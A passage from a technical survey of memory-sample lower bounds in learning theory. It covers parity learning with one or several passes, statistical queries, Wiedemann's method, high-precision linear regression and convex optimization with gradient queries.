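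The barrier does not apply to very short parities. Kol and colleagues describe a learner that picks a random fraction 1/t of the input positions and stores only those parts of the next samples. It looks for a parity that fits, tests it on fresh samples, and starts again with a new choice of positions if the test fails. An attempt can succeed only if the chosen positions include all s relevant ones. The memory falls by a factor of t, while the number of attempts grows to about t^s. With s = 3 and t = 10, the learner uses a tenth of the memory but about a thousand times as many samples. If s is at most of order log n / log log n, this learner can work with less memory than one full sample takes up and a number of samples polynomial in n. For larger s, every learner needs either more than linear memory or more than polynomially many samples.

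These limits apply to samples and memory, so a learner with enough of both might still need a long time. *Hardness of Learning Juntas and Decision Trees from Subexponential LWE* (2026) proves that juntas and decision trees are hard to learn in reasonable time even without a memory limit, assuming that "learning with errors", the problem of finding a hidden vector from slightly wrong linear equations, is very slow to solve.

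Sparse strings also improve the encryption scheme based on parity. Kol and colleagues showed that Alice and Bob can draw their secret from a smaller set. Their key then has only k bits, and it stays secure against attackers with memory well below n·k for a number of uses exponential in a small multiple of k. Garg, Raz and Tal kept the long key but made the public string sparse. If that string has s ones, encrypting a bit takes about s·log n steps instead of n.

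Quadratic polynomials show why it helps to treat rows and columns separately. With v = 100 input bits and no constant term, such a polynomial has 5,050 possible terms, one for each single bit and each pair of bits. Learning the polynomial means learning a parity over these terms, but only 100 bits of each sample are random. The table therefore has 2^5,050 columns and only 2^100 rows. A learner can store about 5,050 samples of 101 bits each, or about 510,000 bits in total, and solve for the coefficients. It can instead wait for inputs with only one or two ones, which reveal the coefficients almost directly. This reduces the memory to about 5,050 bits but takes around 2^100 samples.

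Beame, Oveis Gharan and Yang (2017), in *Time-Space Tradeoffs for Learning from Small Test Spaces*, independently proved that no learner can do much better than these two methods, because any learner needs either memory of order N·v or a number of samples exponential in v. Raz's singular-value method gives no useful bound here. A learner that remembers one label can predict it perfectly when the same input comes up again, and in a table with so few rows the singular value is too crude to show that the other labels remain unpredictable. Beame and colleagues replaced the singular value with a curve that shows how predictable the labels can become as the posterior grows more concentrated.

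### Labels that are sometimes wrong

Suppose each parity label is right with probability 1/2 + ε. Garg, Kothari and colleagues proved in *Memory-Sample Lower Bounds for Learning Parity with Noise* (2021) that a learner then needs either memory of order n²/ε or exponentially many samples. The same factor of 1/ε applies to every class that meets the extractor condition, so the general memory threshold becomes k·ℓ/ε.

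Noise changes the proof very little. A noisy label makes some candidates more likely than others without ruling any out, so an exceptional sample can multiply the overlap by at most about 1 + 2ε, whereas without noise it could double the overlap. The proof can therefore use the power k/(2ε) instead of k, which lowers the probability of reaching an informative state.

The best method they give stores about n/ε² samples and looks for a string that agrees with clearly more than half of the labels. Each sample carries only about ε² bits of information about the hidden string, so no learner can succeed with far fewer. Storing n/ε² samples takes order n²/ε² bits. For n = 1,000 and labels that are right 55% of the time, the lower bound is of order 20 million bits and the method uses order 400 million. Garg, Kothari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that the higher figure is the true threshold,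 and expected a proof to need ideas beyond the extractor condition.

### Statistical queries

A statistical query learner chooses a function of an input and its label, and receives the function's average over the data to within some tolerance τ. It never sees individual samples, but it can use each answer to choose its next query. Michael Kearns introduced this model to study learning from noisy labels, because small errors in the averages don't harm such a learner.

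To answer a query, a one-pass learner can average the chosen function over about 1/τ² fresh samples, which takes only a running total and a counter. Remembering all the answers could still take a lot of memory if there are many queries. Steinhardt and colleagues showed how to avoid this by turning each query into yes-or-no questions for which at least one of the two possible answers would rule out a quarter or more of the remaining candidate functions. The learner records only the answers that rule out that many, each with the number of its question. Any unrecorded answer must be the one that rules out less than a quarter, so the learner can reconstruct it. If the class has 2^1,000 functions, the learner records at most about 2,400 answers. With a million questions, each question number takes about 20 bits, for a total of about 50,000 bits. The reconstruction may take a very long time, but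 it needs no more samples.

This gives a general way to find tasks that need little memory, but parity learning is not one of them. For any function of the input, the squares of its correlations with all 2^n parities add up to its mean square. If its values lie between −1 and 1, it can have a correlation above τ with at most 1/τ² parities. For every other parity, the learner may receive the same uninformative answer, so each query tests at most 1/τ² of the 2^n candidates. For n = 100 and a tolerance τ of one in a million, the standard bound is about 6 × 10^17 queries, even though each answer averages about a trillion samples.

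Steinhardt and colleagues also proved that two kinds of learner can solve exactly the same tasks. One makes polynomially many statistical queries, with errors no smaller than one over a polynomial. The other uses polynomially many samples but records only order log n bits about each. Grouping samples into batches doesn't necessarily help. If each batch contains n/4 parity samples and the learner records at most n/16 bits per batch, the learner still needs exponentially many batches. If each batch contains n samples, one bit per batch is enough, because a batch that large nearly determines the hidden string and the learner can record a different bit of the string from each batch.

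However, a learner that uses little memory is not always a statistical query learner. If the hidden parity involves only the first √n input bits, a learner can ignore the rest of each sample and use Gaussian elimination on those bits, which takes order n bits of memory. A statistical query learner needs a number of queries exponential in √n to learn the same parity.

### Gradient training on long parities

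Steinhardt and colleagues note that most common learning algorithms can work with statistical queries instead of samples. Gradient training adjusts each of a network's parameters according to how a small change in it would affect the average error over a batch of samples. If the batches are large or training adds noise to the gradients, each entry of the gradient is a true average plus a small error, which is what a statistical query returns.

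For squared error, the labels affect the gradient entry for a parameter only through their correlation with the network's sensitivity, meaning how much its output on each input changes with that parameter. The rule about squared correlations applies here too, so for a typical hidden string, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels is only about 2^(−n/2) times the typical size of the sensitivity. For n = 100 that is about 10^(−15), and detecting it would take a batch of around 10^30 samples. Larger noise or rounding error hides it, so the network receives practically the same updates for almost every hidden string.

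Parities of a few bits don't have this problem. There are only 161,700 parities of three bits out of 100, so the same calculation allows a signal of about 1/400, which a batch of a few hundred thousand samples can detect.

The failure on long parities comes from averaging, which doesn't preserve the separate equations that elimination uses. Memory is not the obstacle, since for n = 100 elimination needs only about 10,000 bits, the size of some 300 ordinary network parameters. The argument doesn't cover training on single samples with precise arithmetic, because an update from one sample can depend on all of its bits and may store some of them in the parameters. The theorem about memory still applies to this kind of training, but it rules out success only for networks whose whole state is below the threshold.

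### Classes that the condition does not reach

The extractor condition fails badly for functions on a line that give −1 to every input below a hidden cutoff and +1 to every input above it. It fails because the inputs in the upper half and the cutoffs in the lower half form a block that contains a quarter of the table, and all its entries are +1. These functions are also easy to learn, because the learner needs to remember only the highest input labeled −1 and the lowest labeled +1. Sparse linear classifiers also have large biased blocks, because each relevant input pushes the label in one direction, so proving limits on learning them requires other arguments.

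A table with very few rows also does little to rule out learning with limited memory. If each sample reveals one randomly chosen bit of an n-bit string, the learner can fill in the string as the bits arrive. Beame and colleagues point out that this takes order n bits of memory and order n·log n samples. The table has only n rows, so a bound exponential in the logarithm of the number of rows is only polynomial in n.

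The condition is sufficient for a memory barrier, but a class can be hard without meeting it. In *Towards a combinatorial characterization of bounded memory learning*, Gonen, Lovett and Moshkovitz (2020) looked for a property that would exactly separate the easy classes from the hard ones. They count a class as learnable with bounded memory if some learner uses far less memory than it would take to store enough samples, and far fewer samples than it would take to try every function. Their proposed test uses the statistical query dimension, the largest number d such that the class contains d functions whose pairwise correlations are all at most 1/d. This dimension is 2^n for parities.

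This dimension can be misleading if it is measured only on the distribution that the samples come from. For example, functions might agree on 99% of inputs and differ like parities on the remaining 1%. The dimension is then small because the functions are almost identical on average, but a learner that must be right 99.9% of the time still has to learn the parity. Gonen and colleagues therefore require the dimension to be small for every nearby distribution too, meaning any that changes each input's probability by at most a given factor.

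If the dimension is at most d for all distributions within a factor of about d of the original, their learner reaches 99% accuracy with memory of order log d times the logarithm of the number of functions. The number of samples grows polynomially with d and only slightly faster than that logarithm. The learner finds a rule that is slightly better than guessing, finds more rules by concentrating on the inputs where its earlier ones do badly, and combines them by majority vote. It changes the emphasis by randomly skipping some incoming samples, so it doesn't need to store any for reuse. Conversely, they prove that if a learner succeeds with b bits of memory and m samples, the dimension is at most a polynomial in m or 2^(order √b), whichever is larger. At 99% accuracy, this result covers only distributions within a constant factor of the original.

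The gap between these two ranges of distributions closes when the inputs and functions are similar in number and the permitted error is small enough, though not as small as one over a fixed power of their number. In that case, the classes learnable with bounded memory are exactly those that a statistical query learner can learn with few queries. The example of a parity on the first √n bits falls outside this result because it has far more inputs than functions. Gonen and colleagues conjectured that their test works for every level of accuracy, but they could not prove it for a fixed error such as 1%.

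## Parity functions when the samples can be read again

A one-pass learner needs order n² bits of memory or exponentially many samples to find the hidden string of a parity function, because it cannot go back for a sample it did not store. A q-pass learner reads the same list of samples q times, so it can return to samples it did not store. Any fixed number of passes reduces the memory requirement by at most a constant factor. A number of passes proportional to n reduces it to order n bits, about what it takes to write down the hidden string. The memory requirement is unknown for a wide range of pass counts between these two cases.

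### Why the one-pass proof fails

In a second pass, the samples are no longer new to the learner. Lyu and colleagues show why this undermines the one-pass measure of progress, using an imaginary learner that has somehow found the hidden string x during the first pass. The learner adds x to the first input string a₁, bit by bit, and stores only the result. With x = 101 and a₁ = 110, it stores 011. Because a₁ was random, 011 is equally likely whatever x is, so the posterior distribution of x given this memory state is still uniform. By the one-pass measure, the learner has made no progress, but when it reads a₁ again, it can add a₁ to 011 and recover x.

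No learner with little memory can find x in the first pass, so this learner does not exist. But a proof that considers each pass separately cannot rule it out.

*Time-Space Lower Bounds for Two-Pass Learning* (Garg, Raz and Tal, 2019) solves this by giving the learner extra memory. During the second pass, the modified learner also reruns the first pass and stores the state in which the first pass ended. This at most triples the memory, which matters little for a bound on growth. The state at the end of the second pass then determines the state at the end of the first. The posterior at that final state is the same as for a learner that made only one pass, starting from the state where the first pass ended, so the one-pass method can be used again.

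### Samples that the learner remembers

Samples that split the candidates unevenly raise the overlap with the target posterior, but they are exponentially rare in a single pass. With a second pass, the learner can guarantee one by storing a sample during the first. When that sample returns, the learner already knows its label, so all the remaining candidates fall on the same side of the split.

Storing a sample takes about n bits, so a learner with a small fraction of n² bits can remember only a small fraction of n samples. If each remembered sample only doubled the overlap, these samples would not be enough for the learner to succeed, because it needs more doublings than it has remembered samples. But when a label arrives that has probability only 2^(−Δ) given the memory state, the overlap can grow by a factor of 2^Δ.

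Garg and colleagues set a cut-off at a label probability of about 2^(−√n). Labels below it are so rare that a learner is unlikely to meet one in fewer than 2^(order √n) samples. Any other remembered sample raises the overlap by a factor of at most about 2^(√n). The learner therefore needs to remember order √n samples to make real progress, which takes order n^1.5 bits. So a two-pass learner for parity functions needs either order n^1.5 bits of memory or at least 2^(order √n) samples. Dagan and Shamir proved the only earlier bounds for several passes, but these were for a different setting and at most a polynomial number of samples.

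Nobody knew a two-pass algorithm that came close to n^1.5 bits, and Lyu and colleagues proved in 2023 that there is none. Their proof replaces the cut-off with a counter. Whenever a remembered sample arrives with a label that had probability 2^(−Δ), the counter goes up by Δ. The remembered samples can have raised the overlap by a factor of at most about 2 to the power of the counter. Ten labels with a probability of 2^(−10) each are together as unlikely as one label with a probability of 2^(−100), and both add 100 to the counter, so the learner gains nothing from how the improbability is divided among labels.

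Each factor of 2^Δ occurs with probability about 2^(−Δ), so after a small correction the average of 2^counter stays close to 1. The probability that 2^counter exceeds 2^(εn) is therefore at most about 2^(−εn), and the counter almost never reaches εn. So the proof still works when the number of remembered samples is proportional to n. This raises the two-pass bound to order n² bits of memory or 2^(order n) samples, the same form as for one pass.

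These probabilities apply only to a second pass that starts from a state fixed in advance. But the second pass starts from the final state of the first, which depends on every sample, so lucky labels might be likely from that state. Garg and colleagues had already proved a "transfer lemma" that limits this effect. The first pass is itself a one-pass learner with little memory, so it can do little to match its final state to the hidden string and the samples. If an event has probability at most 2^(−cn) from every fixed starting state, it has probability at most 2^(−(c−ε)n) from the final state of the first pass, for some small ε.

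### Three or more passes

For every number of passes q from two upwards, Lyu and colleagues proved that a learner needs at least n²/c_q bits of memory or exp(n/c_q) samples, where

c_q = C·100^(3^q)

and C is a fixed constant. A learner below both limits succeeds with probability at most 2^(−n/c_q). Nobody had previously proved a nontrivial bound of this kind for three passes.

For any fixed q, c_q is a constant, so memory must still grow as n², but the constant is enormous. Leaving out C, it is 10^18 for two passes, 10^54 for three and 10^162 for four. Every learner needs about n bits anyway, because a learner with b bits has only 2^b possible final states and so can give at most 2^b different answers. The three-pass formula exceeds this minimum only for hidden strings of more than 10^54 bits. The first two-pass proof was no more practical, with a constant below 10^(−10). By contrast, Raz's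 one-pass theorem gives a threshold of 40,000 bits for a 1,000-bit string. The results for several passes settle how fast the memory requirement grows, but they give no guarantee for problems of realistic size.

The transfer lemma makes c_q grow. The proof for q passes uses the theorem for q−1 passes, so each extra pass applies the lemma again and increases c_q considerably. When 3^q reaches the logarithm of n to base 100, which happens at q around log log n, c_q equals n. The memory bound is then only about n bits, and the sample bound is a constant. If q grows more slowly than log log n, the memory bound still exceeds n^1.99, or any other power below 2, once n is large enough.

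Lyu and colleagues ask whether c_q could grow only exponentially in q, or even polynomially. Exponential growth would extend the bound to order log n passes, and polynomial growth would extend it to some small power of n.

The theorem also covers other classes of functions, including sparse parities, juntas and small decision trees. If a table of labels meets the extractor condition with parameters k, ℓ and r, a q-pass learner needs memory of order k·min(k, ℓ)/c_q or at least 2^(order r/c_q) samples. The one-pass threshold was k·ℓ, so the result is weaker when a task has many more functions than inputs. For quadratic polynomials in v bits, k is at most v, so the new threshold is at most of order v² bits, which a learner needs just to write down the coefficients.

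Later work has extended multi-pass bounds to simpler tasks. Li, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Multi-Pass Memory Lower Bounds for Learning Problems*, studied learners that must decide which of two given biases a coin has.

### Elimination without storing the equations

Lyu and colleagues also gave an algorithm that learns parity functions in q passes with order n²/log q bits. It treats the table of n samples as a grid of K × K square blocks and carries out Gaussian elimination on whole blocks, without storing the partly solved table. When it needs the contents of a block after a given step, it recomputes them from at most four blocks of the previous step. It recomputes those blocks in the same way, back to the original samples, which it reads from the list.

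Recomputing one block after K steps takes up to 4^K passes. The learner holds at most about four blocks for each step at any moment, and each block has (n/K)² bits, so it needs on the order of n²/K bits of memory. Elimination also requires the block on the diagonal to be invertible at every step, which has probability at least 1/4 each time. The learner therefore repeats the whole procedure about 4^K times with new samples. All the repetitions together fit into q passes if K is a fifth of log₂ q.

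This result also concerns growth rates. With the constants in the proof, the algorithm uses about 40n²/log₂ q bits, so it would need more than 2^160 passes to use less memory than compact one-pass elimination, which takes n²/4 bits. But it does prove that memory of order n² is no longer required once the number of passes grows with n, however slowly.

### Wiedemann's method

A much older method from linear algebra saves far more memory. Wiedemann introduced it in 1986 for large systems of equations whose coefficients are mostly zero, where elimination would replace zeros with nonzero numbers and run out of memory. The method only multiplies vectors by the table of coefficients and never changes the table.

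A learner that rereads its samples can do such a multiplication in one pass. Take n samples from the list, and let A be the table whose rows are their input strings. The hidden string x satisfies Ax = b, where b is the string of labels. Suppose the learner has an n-bit string v in memory. From the first sample, whose input string is a₁, the learner computes the bit a₁·v and stores it as the first bit of a new string. The second sample gives the second bit, and so on. At the end of the pass, the new string is Av. The learner has held only 2n bits, plus the current sample.

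The first pass collects b, and further passes produce Ab, A²b, A³b and so on. Any n + 1 strings of n bits include some that add up to zero, so the learner must find such a relation by the time it reaches Aⁿb. As Mohapatra (2026) explains in *Near-Quadratic Time Multivariate Polynomial Interpolation*, a relation that includes b gives x directly.

In the three-bit example, removing the redundant sample leaves the inputs 110, 011 and 100, all with label 1, so b = 111. Multiplying repeatedly by A gives Ab = 001, A²b = 010 and A³b = 110. These satisfy b + Ab + A³b = 000, so b = A(b + A²b). The hidden string is therefore x = b + A²b = 111 + 010 = 101.

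Storing all these strings to find the relation would take about n² bits, which the method is meant to avoid. Instead, the learner picks a random string u at the start and records only one bit, u·Aⁱb, for each string. Any relation among the strings also holds among the bits. With u = 100, the first six bits are 1, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, and from the fourth onwards each is the sum of the bits two and three places before it. This matches the relation b + Ab + A³b = 000. In general, 2n bits are enough for the standard Berlekamp–Massey algorithm to find the shortest rule that fits them. *Computational linear algebra over finite fields* (Dumas and Pernet, 2012) describes the procedure. The learner then makes another n passes to recompute the strings and add up the ones it needs.

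This takes about 3n passes. Storing u, the recorded bits and the two strings in use requires about 5n bits. For n = 1,000, a learner can find x with 5,000 bits of memory by reading 1,000 samples 3,000 times. A one-pass learner with twice that memory would fail even with 2^66 samples.

This method can fail because a thousand random samples determine x only 29% of the time. The rest of the time, some of them are redundant. The string u may also miss part of the relation. For arithmetic with two elements, Wiedemann guaranteed only that a random u captures all of it with probability at least 1/(6 log₂ n), or 1.7% for n = 1,000, as Harrison, Johnson and Saunders (2014) report in *Probabilistic analysis of Wiedemann's algorithm for minimal polynomial computation*. The learner can detect a failure by testing its answer on a few more samples, then try again with other samples and another u.

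The method relies on every label being correct. If one of the n labels is wrong and A is invertible, the method returns the wrong x.

### Fewer passes with more memory

Between one pass and 3n passes, a learner can use more memory to make fewer passes by working with several strings at once. In the block version of Wiedemann's method, k strings replace b and another k replace u. Each pass multiplies the first k strings by A and records k² bits. By the operation counts in *Resolution of Linear Algebra for the Discrete Logarithm Problem* (2014), the first stage needs about 2n/k multiplications instead of 2n. The second stage shrinks in the same proportion.

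For parity samples, these counts give about 3n/k passes and 6nk bits of memory, or 600 passes and 30,000 bits when k = 5 and n = 1,000. A learner with q passes needs on the order of n²/q bits, for any q up to order n. This is much less than the n²/log q bits of repeated elimination, and it falls below the memory used by compact one-pass elimination before q reaches 100.

Blocks also make failures rarer. Harrison and colleagues give an exact formula for the probability that the recorded bits preserve the full relation for the worst possible table. For n = 1,000, this probability is about 88% with blocks of five strings and 99.6% with blocks of ten. With blocks of 22, the failure rate is around one in a million. The block method is well tested in practice. *Comparing the difficulty of factorization and discrete logarithm* (2020) used it to factor a 240-digit number, multiplying 64 binary vectors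 at a time.

The block method also limits how much the lower bound can improve. Since order n²/q bits are enough, c_q must grow at least in proportion to q. Lyu and colleagues also left open whether a number of passes smaller than every fixed power of n could reduce the memory to, say, n^1.9 bits. The block method does not settle this, because it needs about n^0.1 passes to do so.

### Samples in read-only storage

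Wiedemann's method also works with samples in read-only storage, since it only needs to read them in order. For n = 1,000, it looks up about three million samples, counting repeats. Sharan, Sidford and Valiant (2019), in *Memory-Sample Tradeoffs for Linear Regression with Small Error*, had already noted that a learner with order n samples in read-only storage can find x in polynomial time with order n working memory, and credited this to Kong. They stressed that the exponential bound depends on the samples arriving as a random stream.

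A stored list is a poor substitute for memory, though, when the number of passes is fixed, because in each pass the learner can multiply by A only as many strings as it can hold.

The table compares the best of these methods with the proved limits. If a learner has less memory than the amount in the fourth column, it needs exponentially or nearly exponentially many samples, except where the entry is n, which is the minimum memory for any learner.

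| Number of passes q | Memory that is enough, in bits | Samples used | Proved minimum memory, in bits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about n²/4 | about 2n | just under n²/12 | Settled up to a constant factor |
| 2, 3 or any fixed number | order n² | order n | order n² | Settled up to a constant factor |
| Growing more slowly than log log n | order n²/q | order n | n²/c_q | Nearly settled: both exceed n^1.99 for large n |
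| From about log log n to just below order n | order n²/q | order n | about n | **Unsettled** |
| Order n or more | order n | order n | about n | Settled up to a constant factor |

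## Linear regression to high precision

Linear regression is the real-number version of parity learning. The hidden string is now a vector x of d real numbers, with length 1. Each input a has d independent entries drawn from a standard normal distribution. Its label b is the inner product a·x (multiply matching entries and add the results) plus an error of at most 2^(−d/5). For d = 1,000 that error is below 10^(−60), so each sample is still an almost exact linear equation. The learner must output a vector within distance ε of x.

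Sharan and colleagues say that one of the original motives for the conjecture about parities was to understand how much memory regression needs. They proved in 2019 that learners with less than about d² bits of memory face a penalty in regression too, but the one they could prove is tiny compared with the penalty for parities.

### Solving the equations or correcting a guess

With enough memory, a learner can store d samples and solve the equations. Solving them amplifies rounding errors, but for random inputs almost always by no more than a power of d. So when ε is at most 1/d, order log(1/ε) bits per number are enough, for a total of order d²·log(1/ε) bits. For d = 1,000 and ε = 10^(−30), the learner needs 1,000 samples and a little over 100 million bits.

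The randomized Kaczmarz method stores only a current guess g. The vectors that fit a sample exactly form a flat surface, and the method moves the guess to the nearest point on it:

new guess = g + ((b − a·g) / |a|²) × a.

Suppose x is (0.6, 0.8) and the learner starts from (0, 0). The input (2, 1) with label 2 moves the guess to (0.8, 0.4), reducing its distance to x from 1 to 0.45. The input (1, 3) with label 3 then moves it to (0.9, 0.7), at a distance of 0.32. The guess now fits the second sample but no longer fits the first, predicting 2.5 instead of 2. Elimination would have found x from these two samples. Sharan's *Memory as a lens to understand efficient learning and optimization* gives a similar example, in which gradient descent needs twelve samples to get within about 0.01 of a vector that elimination finds from two.

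Each Kaczmarz update is a step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which changes its parameters a little after each sample in the direction that reduces the error on that sample fastest. The Kaczmarz step is just large enough to reduce this error to zero.

The proof that the guess converges comes from Strohmer and Vershynin's *A randomized Kaczmarz algorithm with exponential convergence*. The hidden vector x lies on the same flat surface as the new guess, so the step is at a right angle to the line from the new guess to x. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance to x falls by the squared length of the step. For Gaussian inputs, every direction of a is equally likely, so a step removes on average 1/d of the squared distance. Halving the error takes about 1.4d samples, and reaching ε takes about 2d·ln(1/ε). In the example with d = 1,000 and ε = 10^(−30), the learner needs about 138,000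 samples and a little over 100,000 bits. It therefore uses a thousandth of the memory and 138 times as many samples.

### The lower bound

For a target error of ε = d^(−r), with r at most of order d/log d, Sharan and colleagues proved that a one-pass learner with at most d²/4 bits of memory needs at least order d·log r samples to succeed with probability 2/3. When r is at least of order log d, this bound is of order d·log log(1/ε).

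For d = 1,000 the threshold is 250,000 bits, which is more than enough memory for Kaczmarz but too little to store the equations. At ε = 10^(−30), log(1/ε) is about 100 in base 2 and log log(1/ε) is about 6.6. Ignoring constants, the lower bound is therefore 6.6d samples, while Kaczmarz uses 100d and elimination uses d. Tightening the target to 10^(−60) doubles the number of samples Kaczmarz needs but raises the lower bound by only d. Sharan and colleagues knew of no method that beats Kaczmarz with the same memory, and left open whether one exists.

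Regression cannot have an exponential penalty like the one for parities, because Kaczmarz already succeeds with order d·log(1/ε) samples. It can do so because a rough answer is useful in regression. For Gaussian inputs, the average squared error of a guess's predictions equals the guess's squared distance from x. A guess within 0.1 of x therefore predicts labels of variance 1 with an average squared error of at most 0.01. With d = 1,000, Kaczmarz gets that close after about 4,600 samples, and it can then discard them and keep improving the guess. A parity learner has no such intermediate results to build on, because a nearly correct guess at the hidden string is useless for prediction.

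Estimating the mean of d-dimensional data is easier still. *The Cost of Working Memory in Streaming Mean Estimation* (2026) puts the memory needed to reach a small fixed error with the fewest possible samples at order d·log d bits.

### The proof by stages

Like the proof for general tables of labels, this proof measures progress by the overlap between the learner's current posterior and the posterior at some informative state. The proof for parities relies on the next label looking almost random to a learner that knows little about x. But in regression, even a learner with little memory can soon predict labels roughly, so Sharan and colleagues divide the stream into stages. In stage t, the learner may already know x to within about 2^(−t), and a state counts as informative only if its posterior is about as concentrated as it would be if that error were halved.

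In d dimensions, halving the radius of a ball divides its volume by 2^d, so to finish a stage the learner has to raise the overlap by a factor of about 2^d. Each sample (a, b) cuts the posterior down to a thin slice of vectors whose inner product with a is almost exactly b. The overlap grows if the slice contains a larger share of the target's weight than of the current posterior's.

If both posteriors are round, as they roughly are for a gradient method, a random slice contains at most a few times as much of one posterior as of the other. The learner then needs order d samples in each of about log(1/ε) stages, for a total of order d·log(1/ε), which is what Kaczmarz uses.

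However, a learner with d²/4 bits can also store some equations to high precision, which makes its posterior thin in some directions and wide in others. For posteriors of any shape, Sharan and colleagues could only limit the typical growth per sample to a factor of about d³·2^(20t), so stage t still takes at least order d/(t + log d) samples. This minimum shrinks as t grows, and its sum over all stages grows only as the logarithm of their number, which produces the second logarithm in the theorem.

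As with parities, the proof uses the memory limit to bound the number of states. The learner reaches any particular informative state with probability at most about 2^(−0.275d²). With d²/4 bits of memory, it has only 2^(0.25d²) states at each step, so it is unlikely to reach any informative state.

The proved lower bound has a weak constant. Adding up the stage lengths that the proof allows gives roughly (d/80) ln r samples. Every learner needs about d samples anyway, since fewer equations leave x undetermined, and the bound exceeds that only in more than 10^35 dimensions. The theorem therefore shows that the penalty grows without limit as d and the required precision increase, but it doesn't guarantee any penalty at d = 1,000.

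### Fitting a given set of equations

A learner that can't draw more samples is in a worse position. *Space lower bounds for linear prediction in the streaming model* (Dagan, Kur and Shamir, 2019) studies learners that read exactly d equations in d unknowns, once and in random order. The inputs have length at most 1, the squared labels sum to at most 1, and an exact solution of length at most 1 exists. The zero vector has a total squared error of at most 1. A learner needs order d² bits of memory to get the error below a certain small constant, even if it succeeds only with a probability exponentially small in d.

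This bound doesn't depend on high precision, and storing the equations matches it up to logarithmic factors. It is consistent with the success of Kaczmarz, because Kaczmarz needs several times d samples to reach even a modest error. Sharan and colleagues' theorem covers learners that can draw any number of fresh samples, and Dagan and colleagues describe it as the stronger result on regression.

Dagan and colleagues derive their bound from a simpler task, in which the learner reads d − 1 random vectors and has to find a direction nearly perpendicular to all of them. The first d/2 vectors span a subspace, and there are 2^(order d²) such subspaces that are all far apart from each other. If two of them, V₁ and V₂, lead to the same memory state halfway through the stream, the learner cannot answer correctly for both. The second half of the stream leaves just one direction perpendicular to both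 V₁ and the new vectors. That direction is random among those perpendicular to V₁, so it is almost certainly not close to perpendicular to V₂. The learner therefore needs a separate state for each subspace, which takes order d² bits.

The same argument covers linear classification, where the learner looks for a flat surface that separates positive from negative points. Each vector v in the simpler task becomes two points, a positive one shifted slightly along a fixed direction and a negative one shifted the opposite way. A surface can separate the two points only if v lies almost within it. The learner needs on the order of d² bits of memory even if the points lie at a distance of order 1/√d from the best surface and it may misclassify a small constant fraction of them.

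Classification needs less memory when the margin is wider. If every point lies at least γ from the best separating surface, the learner can keep a random subset of about 1/γ² points, compress each to about 1/γ² numbers, and find a surface that separates the compressed points. This takes on the order of 1/γ⁴ bits, up to logarithmic factors, however large d is.

A learner that can reread the equations needs much less memory for regression, as it does for parities with Wiedemann's method. The conjugate gradient method uses the table of inputs A only to multiply vectors by A and its transpose. A learner can do both multiplications in one pass by adding up (a·v)a over the samples, where v is its current vector. In exact arithmetic, it can solve the system in d such passes while storing only a few vectors. *The gradient complexity of linear regression* (2019) shows that methods restricted to such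 products need nearly d of them in the worst case.

### Inputs with unequal variances

Dagan and colleagues suspected that efficient one-pass methods exist when the condition number is small. For random inputs, the condition number κ is the ratio of the largest variance of the inputs along any direction to the smallest. It is 1 in the regression problem above, where the variance is the same in every direction. Real data often vary much more in some directions than in others, and each sample then gives little information about the part of x that lies in the directions with low variance.

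Suppose d is 1,000 and the variance is 1 in half of the directions and 1/10,000 in the others. Kaczmarz needs several million samples to halve the error in the weak directions, compared with about 1,400 if the variance were the same in every direction. A learner that stores 1,000 samples and solves the equations needs to keep only a few more digits, because its memory grows with the logarithm of κ.

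Sharan and colleagues conjectured that this gap is unavoidable. They expect that, for any κ up to a polynomial in d, there is a family of Gaussian distributions with condition number κ for which every learner needs either order d² bits of memory or d times a polynomial in κ samples. This would apply even to a learner that only has to find x to within a small constant, so the gap would no longer depend on extreme precision. The conjecture assumes the learner isn't told in advance which directions have low variance; otherwise it could rescale the inputs to make all the variances equal and then use Kaczmarz.

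Some distributions with a large κ are easy, though. *Big-Step-Little-Step* (Kelner, Marsden and colleagues, 2021) presents a method for variances that fall into a few narrow bands. A gradient step large enough to correct the weak directions overshoots in the strong ones and can multiply the error there by as much as κ. The method takes this large step, then reduces that error with a series of small steps, which hardly affect the weak directions. With more than two bands, it nests these series inside each other.

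Under some conditions on the inputs, this method takes order d memory and about d times the product of the squared condition numbers within the bands in samples, both up to logarithmic factors. If the variances lie between 0.0001 and 0.0002 in some directions and between 1 and 10 in the rest, κ is 100,000 but the bands contribute a factor of only 2² × 10² = 400. The method doesn't help if the variances are spread evenly over the whole range, because the condition numbers of adjoining bands multiply back to κ. A family that proves the conjecture would therefore need variances on many scales.

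The conjecture still appears to be open in late 2026. This year's progress has been on learners that query an oracle. *Stronger Memory-Query Tradeoffs for Convex Optimization* (Menart, Nikolov and Shamir, 2026) proved that a deterministic method needs sharply more gradient queries when its memory falls slightly below d² bits. *Exponential memory/query-complexity tradeoffs in high-accuracy feasibility problems* (Yu and Blanchard, 2026) studied the task of finding a point in a small hidden region. It showed that at very high accuracy, too little memory can make the number of queries exponential in a power of the dimension.

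Neither result settles the conjecture, because the oracles in these proofs give answers that a stream of regression samples might not reproduce. However, *Efficient Convex Optimization Requires Superlinear Memory* (2022) points out that a lower bound for regression also applies to convex optimization with noisy gradients, because a regression sample gives an unbiased estimate of the average error at any guess.

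## Convex optimization with gradient queries

An optimization algorithm with a first-order oracle can query any point repeatedly and get the function's exact value and gradient there each time. Under a memory limit, it therefore loses only the earlier answers it did not store. It can recover a lost gradient by querying the same point again, but it needs the point's coordinates to do so, and storing them takes about as much memory as storing the gradient.

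The standard task is to find a point in the unit ball, the set of points within distance 1 of the origin, where a function F of d variables is within ε of its minimum over the ball. F is convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph, so every local minimum is a global minimum. The values of F at two points never differ by more than the distance between them. F may have kinks where several slopes fit, and the oracle may return any of these slopes.

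### Gradient descent and cutting planes

Gradient descent stores a current point x and repeatedly moves it against the gradient g, to x − εg. It also stores the best point so far, because a step can increase F. While F(x) is more than ε above the minimum, convexity guarantees that each step reduces the squared distance to the minimizer by at least ε². This squared distance is at most 1 if the algorithm starts at the origin, so the algorithm finds a point where F is within ε of the minimum in at most 1/ε² queries, regardless of the number of variables.

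Cutting-plane methods use each gradient to rule out part of the ball. The algorithm can discard the side of x that the gradient points to, because F is at least as high there as at x. With one variable, the algorithm can query the midpoint of an interval and halve it each time. With d variables, it can query the center of mass of the remaining region, and any cut through that point removes at least 1/e (about 37%) of the region's volume. The points where F is within ε of its minimum fill at least a fraction (ε/2)^d of the ball. After about 2.2·d·ln(2/ε) queries, the remaining region is smaller than that, so some cut must have removed one of these points. F is no higher at the query that caused that cut than at the removed point, so the query is also within ε of the minimum.

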